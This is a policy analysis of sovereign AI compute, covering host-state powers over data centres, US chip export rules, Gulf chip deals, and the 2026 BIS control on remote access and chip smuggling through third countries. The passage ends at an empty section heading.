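In September 2026, however, the court ordered SAP India to resume all support immediately. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reports that the contract expressly gave Indian law priority over foreign rules and that the judge treated SAP India as separate from its parent. The order is interim, so a full trial could still end differently.

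Indian courts sometimes take foreign sanctions into account. *Sanctions 2026* (Mehrotra, Agrawal and Goel, 2026) describes a case in which Indian subsidiaries of American chemical companies stopped paying an Indian trader because the trader was on the US sanctions list. The tribunal rejected this justification, mainly because the parties, the goods, the currency and the governing law were all Indian. But in June 2026 another court let a bank refuse payments connected with sanctioned Iranian ships. The customer's contract included a duty to comply with sanctions, and the customer had made incorrect disclosures that broke Indian law.

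The Nayara disputes concerned office and business software rather than rented AI chips, but an operator can suspend a chip customer in much the same way, by disabling an account. An Indian court could order Google's subsidiary to reinstate a customer at Visakhapatnam. If local staff can restore the account from inside the building, the order will probably work. If the account system runs from California, the subsidiary may be in the position that SAP India described. Cloud contracts also commonly allow the provider to suspend customers to comply with sanctions, and the June ruling suggests that an Indian court might uphold such a clause.

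A court order can also come too late to help. Nayara was without Microsoft's services for days, but it waited 14 months for the order on SAP. An AI company that lost its chips for that long would probably go bankrupt or move to another provider long before it won in court.

### The argument over sovereign compute

Supporters of sovereign compute say that a country gains autonomy by having its own AI infrastructure. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued that every country needs it and should own "the production of their own intelligence". Canada's government has presented domestic compute as necessary for staying competitive and independent. Nvidia profits if governments agree, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A host state can tax a local data centre, inspect it, reserve part of it for its own universities and take its operator to court, but it can't do these things to one in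 the United States.

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) are more suspicious in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. They studied Nvidia's blog posts on "sovereign" AI and cloud companies' sales material, and argue that these firms have turned sovereignty into a product and get to define what it means. Nvidia supplies the chips and often the models and training courses. It has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India, who will presumably find it easier to keep using Nvidia's products than to switch.

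Their paper distinguishes several meanings of sovereignty, which helps explain why the two sides talk past each other. One is controlling what crosses a border, and another is keeping outside powers from exercising authority inside it. Amazon and Microsoft sell European "sovereign clouds" that keep data within Europe. That serves the first aim, but it doesn't achieve the second if the US government can still give orders to the parent companies. A French digital minister has called such offers "sovereignty-washing".

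Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the oil concessions of the twentieth century. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, a British firm, used complicated royalty formulas to keep its disputes with Iran focused on payments rather than on who controlled the oil. New contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal ownership, but many of those countries lacked the access and expertise to check what the companies were doing. A host state that owns a data centre but can't tell what runs on its chips is in a similar position.

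The comparison with oil producers may overstate the power of governments that host data centres. Oil producers could eventually nationalise their fields because the oil was in their ground and kept its value. A government that seized an AI data centre would get chips with a useful life of roughly five years and would need a foreign supplier to replace them. But host governments can start small, rent from several companies and change suppliers when a contract ends, which oil producers could not do.

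Between these positions are those who accept dependence but want to choose its form. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, who work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, call this managed interdependence. They divide sovereignty into control of data, compute, models and norms (the values and languages that AI systems reflect), and express a government's choice as a small optimisation problem. Openness to foreign technology, *O*, runs from 0 (complete self-reliance) to 1 (fully networked). The government chooses it, along with its spending, to maximise

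*W* = α*S* + (1 − α) *g* ln(1 + *kO*) − λ*pO*.

Here *S* is an index of sovereignty that depends on public spending, and α is the weight the government gives it. The middle term is the benefit of openness, which grows more slowly as openness increases; *g* and *k* set its size and shape. The last term is the cost of exposure to foreign decisions, where *p* is the exposure that each unit of openness adds and λ is how much the government minds it. Setting the marginal benefit equal to the marginal cost gives the best level of openness:

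*O*\* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*, cut off at 0 and 1.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete self-reliance and complete openness are rarely best, but their formula alone doesn't establish this. If α is 0.7, the weight they use to illustrate India's position, and we assume *g* = 1 and *k* = 4, the best policy is full openness when λ*p* is 0.2, openness of 0.35 when it is 0.5, and no openness when it is 1.2. Nobody has measured these parameters, so a government could use the model to justify almost any policy.

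The model has a second difficulty, specific to data centres. It bases compute's contribution to sovereignty on how much public money a government spends on it, so a dollar adds the same amount whether a ministry or Microsoft runs the machines. Who runs them is the most disputed question about sovereign compute, but the model accounts for it only through a general penalty for exposure.

Singh and Sengupta's practical advice is better than their mathematics. They recommend that India run AI for sensitive public services inside the country, write exit and migration terms into cloud contracts, and keep domestic fallbacks for critical work. Nayara would have benefited from a fallback for its email. These measures cost far less than a national supply chain. They also address the weakness in the case for autonomy, which is that a host can stop a service more easily than it can keep one going.

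Managed interdependence is the only realistic option for most host states, since none of them can make advanced AI chips. But the term only fits if the government has decided which services must survive a foreign cut-off and tested whether they would.

### Local, foreign-operated and mixed sites

Reliance's site at Jamnagar, Google's campus at Visakhapatnam and Stargate UAE show how a data centre's ownership affects which governments can use each of the four powers. The table lists the governments best placed to use each power, leaving aside US leverage through chip supply.

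| Power | Locally owned and run (Jamnagar) | Foreign-operated (Visakhapatnam) | Mixed (Stargate UAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain customers' data | India | US through Google; India through the subsidiary, if it has access | US through OpenAI and Oracle |
| Learn who uses the chips | India | US; India if records are local | US; the UAE may know only the tenant |
| Restrict a customer | India | US, subject to Indian courts | US for OpenAI's users; the UAE for G42's tenants |
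| Shut the service off | India | Both | Both |

A host government has the most authority over a site that is locally owned and run. Clear examples are DEEM, Saudi Arabia's government cloud, which a state agency operates for public bodies, and AIRAWAT, an Indian supercomputer at a government research centre in Pune. But this advantage depends on competent staff. If a ministry runs its own cluster badly, its users may get less reliable computing than a foreign company would provide, and may go abroad for it.

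At a foreign-operated site, the host country gets the operator's expertise but can see much less of what happens inside. Its strongest protection is the operator's commercial interest in keeping customers there. Microsoft has many customers in India, and it restored Nayara's service within days, before any court had ruled against the company. A small country with one cloud region and few customers could not count on the same response.

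Mixed sites vary the most because control depends on which company does what. G42 probably owns the chips at Abu Dhabi, so the UAE could stop OpenAI from using the site and keep the hardware, but it would need other engineers and software to run the chips. In China, Microsoft sells its cloud through 21Vianet, a Chinese company that operates the data centres, so Washington has much less access than it would to an American-branded cloud elsewhere.

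Governments can also agree in advance how to settle some conflicts. Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 came with an assurance agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments, and Singh and Sengupta credit that agreement with reducing the risks of dependence. Such an agreement could specify whose order an operator must follow and how much notice a customer gets before a suspension. Without one, a company that receives contradictory orders will probably obey the government that can hurt it more.

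## US chip licences for host countries

A host state gains little power from a data centre without chips, and the US Commerce Department often decides whether the chips arrive. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules. Since January 2025, its policy has moved from worldwide quotas, which it never enforced, to deals with individual governments, and then to new licence requirements for five countries, including Brazil.

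### How US rules reach chips made abroad

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. It covers an Nvidia chip sold to a buyer in Riyadh even if the chip never enters the United States. Nvidia designs the chip in California, a Taiwanese foundry makes it, and another company builds it into a server, often in Asia. The rule applies because the foundry uses American machines and design software. BIS has more than a dozen rules of this type for different goods, countries and buyers, according to *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The rule for advanced chips applies worldwide.

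The controls also apply after a chip is delivered. If one Saudi company sells its servers to another, that sale can need a licence. Morgan Lewis adds that nobody may finance, store, service or use a controlled chip while knowing that someone broke the rules to obtain it. Being aware that a violation is highly probable counts as knowing. A company that breaks these rules abroad risks losing access to further American technology.

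Whether a shipment needs a licence depends mostly on the chips' processing power, the destination and who owns the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures processing power as total processing performance (TPP). The main threshold for data-centre chips has been a TPP of 4,800 since the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An H100, at roughly 16,000, is well above it.

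BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise missile-technology concerns. A:5 and A:6 contain allies and other trusted partners, and A:5 countries get better terms. Under the 2023 rule, exporting advanced chips required a licence for any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The Gulf monarchies were all in D:4, so exports to them needed licences, while exports to most of Latin America and Africa did not.

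A company needs a licence wherever it operates if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS confirmed this in guidance in May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by setting up a subsidiary in Chile.

### The rule that BIS never enforced

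In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required permission to export advanced chips to almost any country. The rule divided the world into three tiers. A small group of close allies kept nearly free access, and China and other embargoed countries remained shut out. The more than 120 countries in between, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Brazil, Chile and Kenya, got national caps.

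The basic cap was 790 million TPP per country up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi will hold about five times as much computing power. Small orders didn't count towards the cap, up to a limit of 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Approved data-centre operators could also exceed the cap. American cloud companies had to keep at least half their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

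Such a system would have kept the spread of compute slow and visible and favoured American operators. It also limited how much computing friendly countries could have. India was capped even though it was already in A:5. Companies and several governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

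The rule remained law for another 18 months. In February 2026 Morgan Lewis was still warning data-centre companies not to rely on non-enforcement in their long-term plans, since this administration or a later one could decide to enforce it. Morgan Lewis also said officials were imposing many of the rule's security conditions anyway, through individual deals.

### The terms of the Gulf deals

The largest of these deals came out of Trump's trip to the Gulf in the week that BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares four deals. The table shows their status in October 2025.

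| Deal | Who runs the AI systems | Money | US safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, UAE (2024) | Microsoft, inside G42's buildings | Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42 | Export licence and a binding assurance agreement |
| Stargate UAE (2025) | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms (expected) | G42 pays for the campus | Partnership between the two governments, with details unsettled |
| Amazon–Humain, Saudi Arabia (2025) | Amazon | Over $5 billion from the two companies | Ordinary export controls |
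| Nvidia–Humain, Saudi Arabia (2025) | Humain | Up to about $6.4 billion, by Chavez's estimate | Ordinary export controls |

The oldest deal, between Microsoft and G42, has the most detailed safeguards. The companies agreed to screen customers to exclude Chinese entities, and a joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks its promises, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. G42 also went beyond the agreement by removing Huawei equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese technology companies.

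The terms of Microsoft's agreement with G42 are stricter than usual, but they rely on Microsoft to enforce them against a company in which it has invested $1.5 billion and holds a board seat. The text is secret, but it seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs, so its restrictions would not apply to what G42 does with other chips.

The quantities in the 2025 deals are far larger. Under a preliminary agreement with Washington, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to American companies operating there. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, a full year's imports would use 1 GW. At that rate, the planned 5 GW campus could be full in about five years, compared with 25 years if it were filled from G42's share alone.

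The UAE promised to invest in Stargate's US sites and cut AI ties with China. Chavez also expected the chip licences to ban Chinese technology and staff from the data centres receiving the chips, require activity logs and audits, and give US officials a right of inspection. Little of this was settled when construction began.

Humain's first order was for 18,000 chips, which would draw about 36 MW, or 7% of the planned capacity of its 500 MW site. Saudi Arabia had no counterpart to the Microsoft agreement or the Emirati partnership, and Humain was to run the Nvidia systems itself. The November 2025 licences still allowed G42 and Humain the same number of chips, up to 35,000 each, and the Commerce Department said it would impose strict security and reporting requirements on both. For the UAE, 35,000 chips is 7% of the reported annual allowance. The US government had promised a great deal but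 was releasing the chips in small batches, so it kept most of its bargaining power for later.

### The UAE moves to group A:5

On 10 July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave up much of the bargaining power that chip licences had given it over the UAE. It moved the country from export-control groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes America's closest partners. The Emirati government and approved companies can now import advanced chips without a licence (BIS, 2026). The new status also makes it easier to buy military equipment, satellites and spacecraft, so chip access was only part of a wider political reward.

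BIS eased its export licensing rules for the UAE, citing the country's close military relationship with the United States, its position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and the May 2025 AI partnership, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). The conflict with Iran probably also influenced the timing. The UAE was playing a growing part in US strategy in that conflict, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

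The US approves companies individually. Freifeld names G42 and its cloud business Core42, along with Amazon, Apple, xAI and other American companies with operations in the country. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie say a shipment is exempt from the licence requirement only if the recipient and every end user are on the approved list. A shipment involving G42 would therefore still need a licence if another company that BIS counts as an end user were not on the list.

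Under the old system, Washington could attach conditions to each licence and refuse the next batch of chips if it disliked how G42 had used the last one. BIS may have made approved companies accept equivalent conditions, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) mentions Emirati commitments to protect US technology. But to refuse G42 chips now, Washington would have to remove it from the list, a public step against a partner it has just praised, and governments usually find it harder to withdraw a privilege than to delay a licence quietly.

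### New requirements for Brazil and South-East Asia

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally abolished the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same document requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which are popular locations for data centres. It also restricts exports to any data centre, wherever it is, that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the older licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 are back in force.

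The new rule took effect immediately, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own rule, and may mean that BIS would have preferred a different one.

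The stated reason for choosing the five countries is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Reports of chips passing through South-East Asia to China go back years, so that region's inclusion is no surprise. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS gave no specific reason for it, and suggests that the most likely reason is the data centre for ByteDance at Pecém.

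If so, the change closes a gap. ByteDance already needed a licence to import advanced chips into Brazil because it is Chinese, but Omnia, the Brazilian company developing the site, could have bought the chips without one and let ByteDance use them. Omnia would now need a licence as well, which helps explain why the banks paused over its loan.

In all five countries, a buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States needs no licence under the new requirement, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, and the first cycle starts on 1 December, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter. Gayed welcomes the exemption as an advantage for US companies over foreign competitors.

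Amazon can therefore fill a Brazilian data centre with chips that a Brazilian company needs a US licence to buy. A local landlord can still own the building and rent space to Amazon, but a project such as SoberanIA's planned "sovereign AI factory" faces an extra delay if a Brazilian body buys the chips. Lenders will take that delay into account. Over time, the exemption should raise the American-operated share of compute in these countries, and so allow US orders to operators to cover more of it.

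BIS also wants host governments to police the rule. It lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a downgrade in their export status. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. A country that needs no licences today could therefore need them before a three-year construction project is finished.

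### The same shipment to six countries

Suppose a supplier wants to send 2,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of 32 million, to a data centre in each of six countries. The Diffusion Rule would have treated all six countries alike. Each order would have been slightly too big for the small-order exemption and, if counted against the national cap, would have used about 4% of it. In December 2026, the treatment depends on the buyer. The table assumes that Saudi Arabia is still in D:4 and that India, Chile and Kenya are still outside the restricted groups, as they were in January 2025.

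| Destination | Local buyer | US-owned buyer | Chinese-owned buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No licence for G42 and other approved buyers | No licence if approved | Licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| India | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Brazil | Licence | No licence, but the exporter must report | Licence |
| Chile | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Kenya | No licence | No licence | Licence |

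It is unclear whether exporters still need a licence to sell some chips to Emirati companies that are not on the approved list. The July rule kept the licence requirement for these companies. But Baker McKenzie's account suggests that, for some chips, it relied on a section of the regulations that the Diffusion Rule had extended worldwide, and BIS rewrote that section in November. Since the UAE is no longer in D:4, the requirement may have lapsed for those chips unless the new text names the country separately. BIS is unlikely to have intended that, so a careful exporter would ask before shipping.

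Amazon needs a licence in Saudi Arabia but not in Brazil, because the exemption for American companies applies only to the five new countries. The rules can also differ between sites in a single project. Cassava, the African company deploying 12,000 Nvidia chips in five countries, would need a licence for the chips going to Egypt if Egypt is still in D:4, but not for those going to Kenya or Nigeria.

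Chile and Kenya now formally have easier access to US chips than Saudi Arabia, which has a partnership with Nvidia and far more money, because they have attracted little attention. If large clusters appeared in either country, or if chips began to go missing there, BIS could add that country to the list of destinations that require a licence. Being exempt from a licence also doesn't give a buyer priority with Nvidia, and price and supply are still the bigger obstacles for most African buyers.

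### The case for exporting and the case for restricting

Supporters of exports argue that a host that builds on American chips becomes dependent on American suppliers, software and engineers. Chavez lists further benefits, including revenue for US companies, Gulf capital for American AI projects and a chance to build security rules into the sites from the start. On this view, if the United States refuses a licence, it loses these benefits and the customer goes to China. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* similarly warned in 2024 that an overly protective policy could push Gulf states towards adversaries' markets.

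Supporters of restriction reply that a host depends on the US only while it wants something more from it. The chips keep working after delivery, whatever the host's foreign policy, and some may end up in China. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a company called Megaspeed obtained Nvidia chips in deals worth $12 billion, and that some of them may have gone to China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a way to close gaps that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

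Washington's leverage after the chips are delivered depends on what the host wants. If Washington stopped all shipments to a host with a large cluster while world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the host's share of that capacity would fall to about 30% of its starting level after one year and 9% after two, even if every chip kept working. This is a serious threat to a government that hopes to stay near the frontier, but a government that only wants to run existing models for its own ministries could ignore it for several years.

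That favours delivering chips in annual batches, and it makes the UAE's licence-free status look like a bad deal for the United States unless the approved list comes with strict conditions. The case for exporting is stronger where an American company runs the systems, because the United States then keeps some control after the chips arrive. It is weakest for sites like Humain's, where the host owns and operates everything and the United States has little influence beyond its power to refuse the next licence.

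American policy towards China complicates the argument. BIS used to refuse almost all applications to sell certain advanced chips to China, but in January 2026 it began to judge them case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register include screening of remote users and a cap on shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers. Morgan Lewis describes a debate over whether the conditions are too weak or so strict that they prevent sales. Either way, an Emirati or Brazilian official could fairly ask why the United States objects to Chinese companies using chips abroad that it might license for sale in China.

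### Chinese chips as an alternative

The argument for exporting is much weaker if a rejected buyer has no other supplier. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. He had an interest in showing that American controls were working, and Huawei's output has almost certainly grown since. But 200,000 is less than half of the UAE's reported annual allowance of Nvidia chips, and each Huawei chip was less powerful than Nvidia's newest.

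Chinese companies have gone to considerable trouble to rent or smuggle American chips, which also suggests that good domestic chips are scarce. While that shortage lasts, exporting hundreds of thousands of chips to the Gulf would slow China's own AI developers.

Using Chinese AI chips also carries a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that certain Chinese AI chips had probably been made in breach of US export rules, because their production relied on American technology. Anyone who uses them without permission could face penalties, including prison, even outside the United States. A Gulf company that also wants Nvidia chips, or has money in American banks, would hesitate to take that risk, while the operator of a Chinese-financed government data centre has less to lose if it does no American business.

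A host country's threat to buy Chinese chips is more believable for small sites than for gigawatt campuses. A few thousand weaker chips can run a translation tool or a government chatbot, and a Chinese supplier may offer a loan with them. Chavez warned in October 2025 that China was improving its chips and expanding its cloud services quickly, so the American advantage may not last.

Pecém should provide better evidence. ByteDance should know what Chinese chips can do, and it could in principle fill the site with them without needing US licences. The banks paused after the November rule, which suggests that they don't yet see Chinese chips as an easy substitute. If the data centre opens in July 2027 with mostly Chinese hardware, other host governments will have much more bargaining power when they next ask for American chips.

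## Renting and smuggling chips through third countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent thousands of H100s in Malaysia, apparently without breaking US export rules, even though it could not import any. The chips stayed in Malaysia while the customer sent them data over a network and got back the results, which included the model's weights after a training run. Export lawyers call this remote access. It differs from smuggling, in which the chips themselves are moved.

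### Why a control on shipments left renting alone

US export rules cover the movement of items such as chips, servers and software between countries or owners. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap for rented computing to January 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its rules. BIS repeated this advice in 2014. It also took the view that a foreigner's use of a program on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download the program.

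The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China covered only chips that the company or its subsidiary acquired. A Malaysian company could therefore buy chips and rent them to a Chinese one, normally without a licence for either transaction.

Renting chips gives a customer less control than owning them, because the operator can see the account and close it. A customer who uses the chips for inference depends on the operator for as long as the service runs. But one who trains a model can copy the weights home, since even a very large model fits on a few hard drives, and then keep the model even if the operator closes the account.

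### How much compute Chinese companies use abroad

There is no good public figure for the amount of computing involved, and BIS did not give one when it announced its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates give a ceiling. If 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, and the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, third countries together had about 2.7 million, compared with about 1.5 million in China.

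Chinese companies can't be using all of the 2.7 million, because Europe, Japan and the Gulf have their own customers. Renting a tenth would add compute equal to 18% of what is inside China, and renting a quarter would add 45%. The true share could well be between a tenth and a quarter, but this is a guess. The rented chips are also probably better than the average chip in China, so these percentages may understate their value for training.

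The total compute in third countries could change quickly. If ByteDance filled the Pecém site with GB300s, the site would have nearly a tenth as much compute as all third countries had at the start of 2026.

### The remote-access control

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026 with a new section of its regulations, 15 CFR 744.24. The section is part of the same rule that introduced chip licences for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, but it applies worldwide. It regulates the supply of chips rather than the renting itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company based in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters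 in one of those places. The bureau reviews applications case by case, so it may approve some.

Suppose an Indian cloud company agrees to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer and then orders the servers. The supplier needs a licence if it knows about the agreement. If the Indian company signs up the Chinese customer a year after delivery, the owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs the licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content does not apply.

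As elsewhere in US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and investigators can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. If a customer has an office in Singapore but its engineers all log in from Shenzhen, the data centre operator would struggle to claim ignorance. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

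Data centres that were already providing this much compute to such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. This grace period does not cover new customers. Data centres that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions".

The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks videos for social media users or products for shoppers. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. However, the exemption depends on how the chips are used, and a cluster that ranks videos may later be able to train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption would need a way to tell whether the customer's use had changed.

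The control also does not seem to apply when a Chinese company rents chips located in the United States, because those chips have not been exported.

### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, added up over the chips that provide the service. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

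12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

These would fill 95 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, which draw just under 1 MW in total. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, so at most about 300 of them would reach the threshold, and fewer if its speed at 4-bit precision gives it a higher TPP. Because the threshold is fixed, fewer chips will be needed to reach it as they improve.

A cluster of 760 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of top speed would complete about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. By 2025 the largest training runs had passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would take about 32,000 H100s on the same assumptions. The BIS threshold is therefore more than 40 times lower than what a frontier training run requires. A low threshold makes sense if the worry is that a developer might combine several rented clusters or use them for inference, but it also covers many customers who could not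 train a frontier model with what they rent.

Capacity at separate sites counts together if the sites are "linked", which Morrison Foerster explains as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Much ordinary cloud computing fits that description. It is less clear whether capacity rented by different customers counts together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one site, neither reaches 760, but together they do. Morrison Foerster counts the site's total, while the rule's explanatory text refers at one point to access for "an entity" and at another to "companies". The firm suggests that companies raise the aggregation method in their public comments.

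### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that also operates in Malaysia, drew the most attention to this trade. US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. No court or agency has publicly found that it did.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In the statement,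 the departments promise action over any criminal conduct that "may have occurred", but they do not say what the inspectors found or whether any chips were missing.

No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), and the joint statement five days later announced none. Singapore's police have found no offence, although investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed is weak evidence of an offence, since a supplier may drop a customer just to avoid the risk.

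The sums in press reports are allegations too. Johnson's figure of $12 billion covers all of Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia, not just diverted chips. The Information has alleged more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China in connection with the case. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server's cost, $7 billion would buy 175,000 chips.

If Megaspeed's chips went to China without a licence, someone broke the law. If they stayed in South-East Asia and Chinese customers rented them, the arrangement may have been lawful at the time, though the November control now restricts such rentals. Total sales alone don't show which happened.

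### Smuggling estimates and prosecutions

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks lawful, and the chips then go to someone other than the declared user. Estimates of how many chips are diverted are rough because the people involved hide what they do. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

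If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, they would equal about 9% of the compute that China had in January 2026. This share overstates how useful smuggled chips are to their owners, because the chips are probably spread among many buyers, who cannot count on the manufacturer for repairs. A developer planning a large training run would have good reason to prefer a rented cluster that is already connected and working.

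The joint statement reports that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. It doesn't say how many have been convicted. If the total were $3 billion, it would pay for 75,000 chips at $40,000 each, or about half of Grunewald and Fist's central estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024 alone. Prosecutors have reached some large operations but have probably missed much of the smuggling. The statement also mentions an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers export control cases of every kind, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

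The new control could increase or reduce smuggling. A Chinese developer that loses its rented cluster has more reason to buy smuggled chips, but operators that must identify their customers and account for their chips may notice diversion sooner. Which effect is larger may depend on how many chips the United States lets Chinese companies buy legally.

### Objections to the control

Lawyers' doubts about BIS's authority mainly concern chips that have already arrived. Requiring a licence for a new shipment is ordinary export control, but BIS's power to require one is less clear when a data centre in Malaysia signs a new customer and no chip moves. BIS can argue that US rules treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. But it spent years telling companies that cloud computing was outside its rules, and a bill to give it express power over remote access passed the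 House of Representatives in 2024 but lapsed in the Senate. Wiley concludes that the control narrows the old position without completely overturning it. Morrison Foerster goes further, calling some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

A lawsuit would face obstacles. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without notice and comment. The act exempts BIS from much of the procedure that companies use to challenge other federal rules. A foreign operator that wants more Nvidia chips also has a reason not to sue.

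A small cloud company in a host country must now trace the ownership of customers that might have parent companies in several countries, and it may have to combine records from several sites. Operators may reasonably complain that Washington is making them do its investigative work, but the cost should be manageable for most of them. Someone who rents one server for a week is far below the threshold of 760 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer at the threshold pays about $13 million a year, so the operator can afford to find out who owns it.

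Critics also expect the control to reduce sales and perhaps help Chinese chipmakers. While advanced chips remain scarce, Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else, so its losses should be small. Operators that built data centres for Chinese tenants face a greater risk, because finding new tenants could take months and they would still have to repay their loans. If chips become plentiful, American suppliers will lose more. Chinese customers might also have better domestic chips by then, which would make the control less effective.

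The shortage of enforcement capacity is harder to answer. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises this problem. The Megaspeed case gives some idea of the pace of enforcement, as seventeen months passed between the inspection and the joint statement, with no charges announced. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company. BIS now has to watch for shipments and also for changes of customer, which leave no customs record.

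Still, BIS can influence a large operator without catching every violation. It can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which cuts the company off from most American technology, or temporarily bar exports to it. A company that expects to buy Nvidia chips every year would be foolish to risk that for one tenant, though a company that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose.

### What operators in the Gulf, India, Brazil and Africa must do

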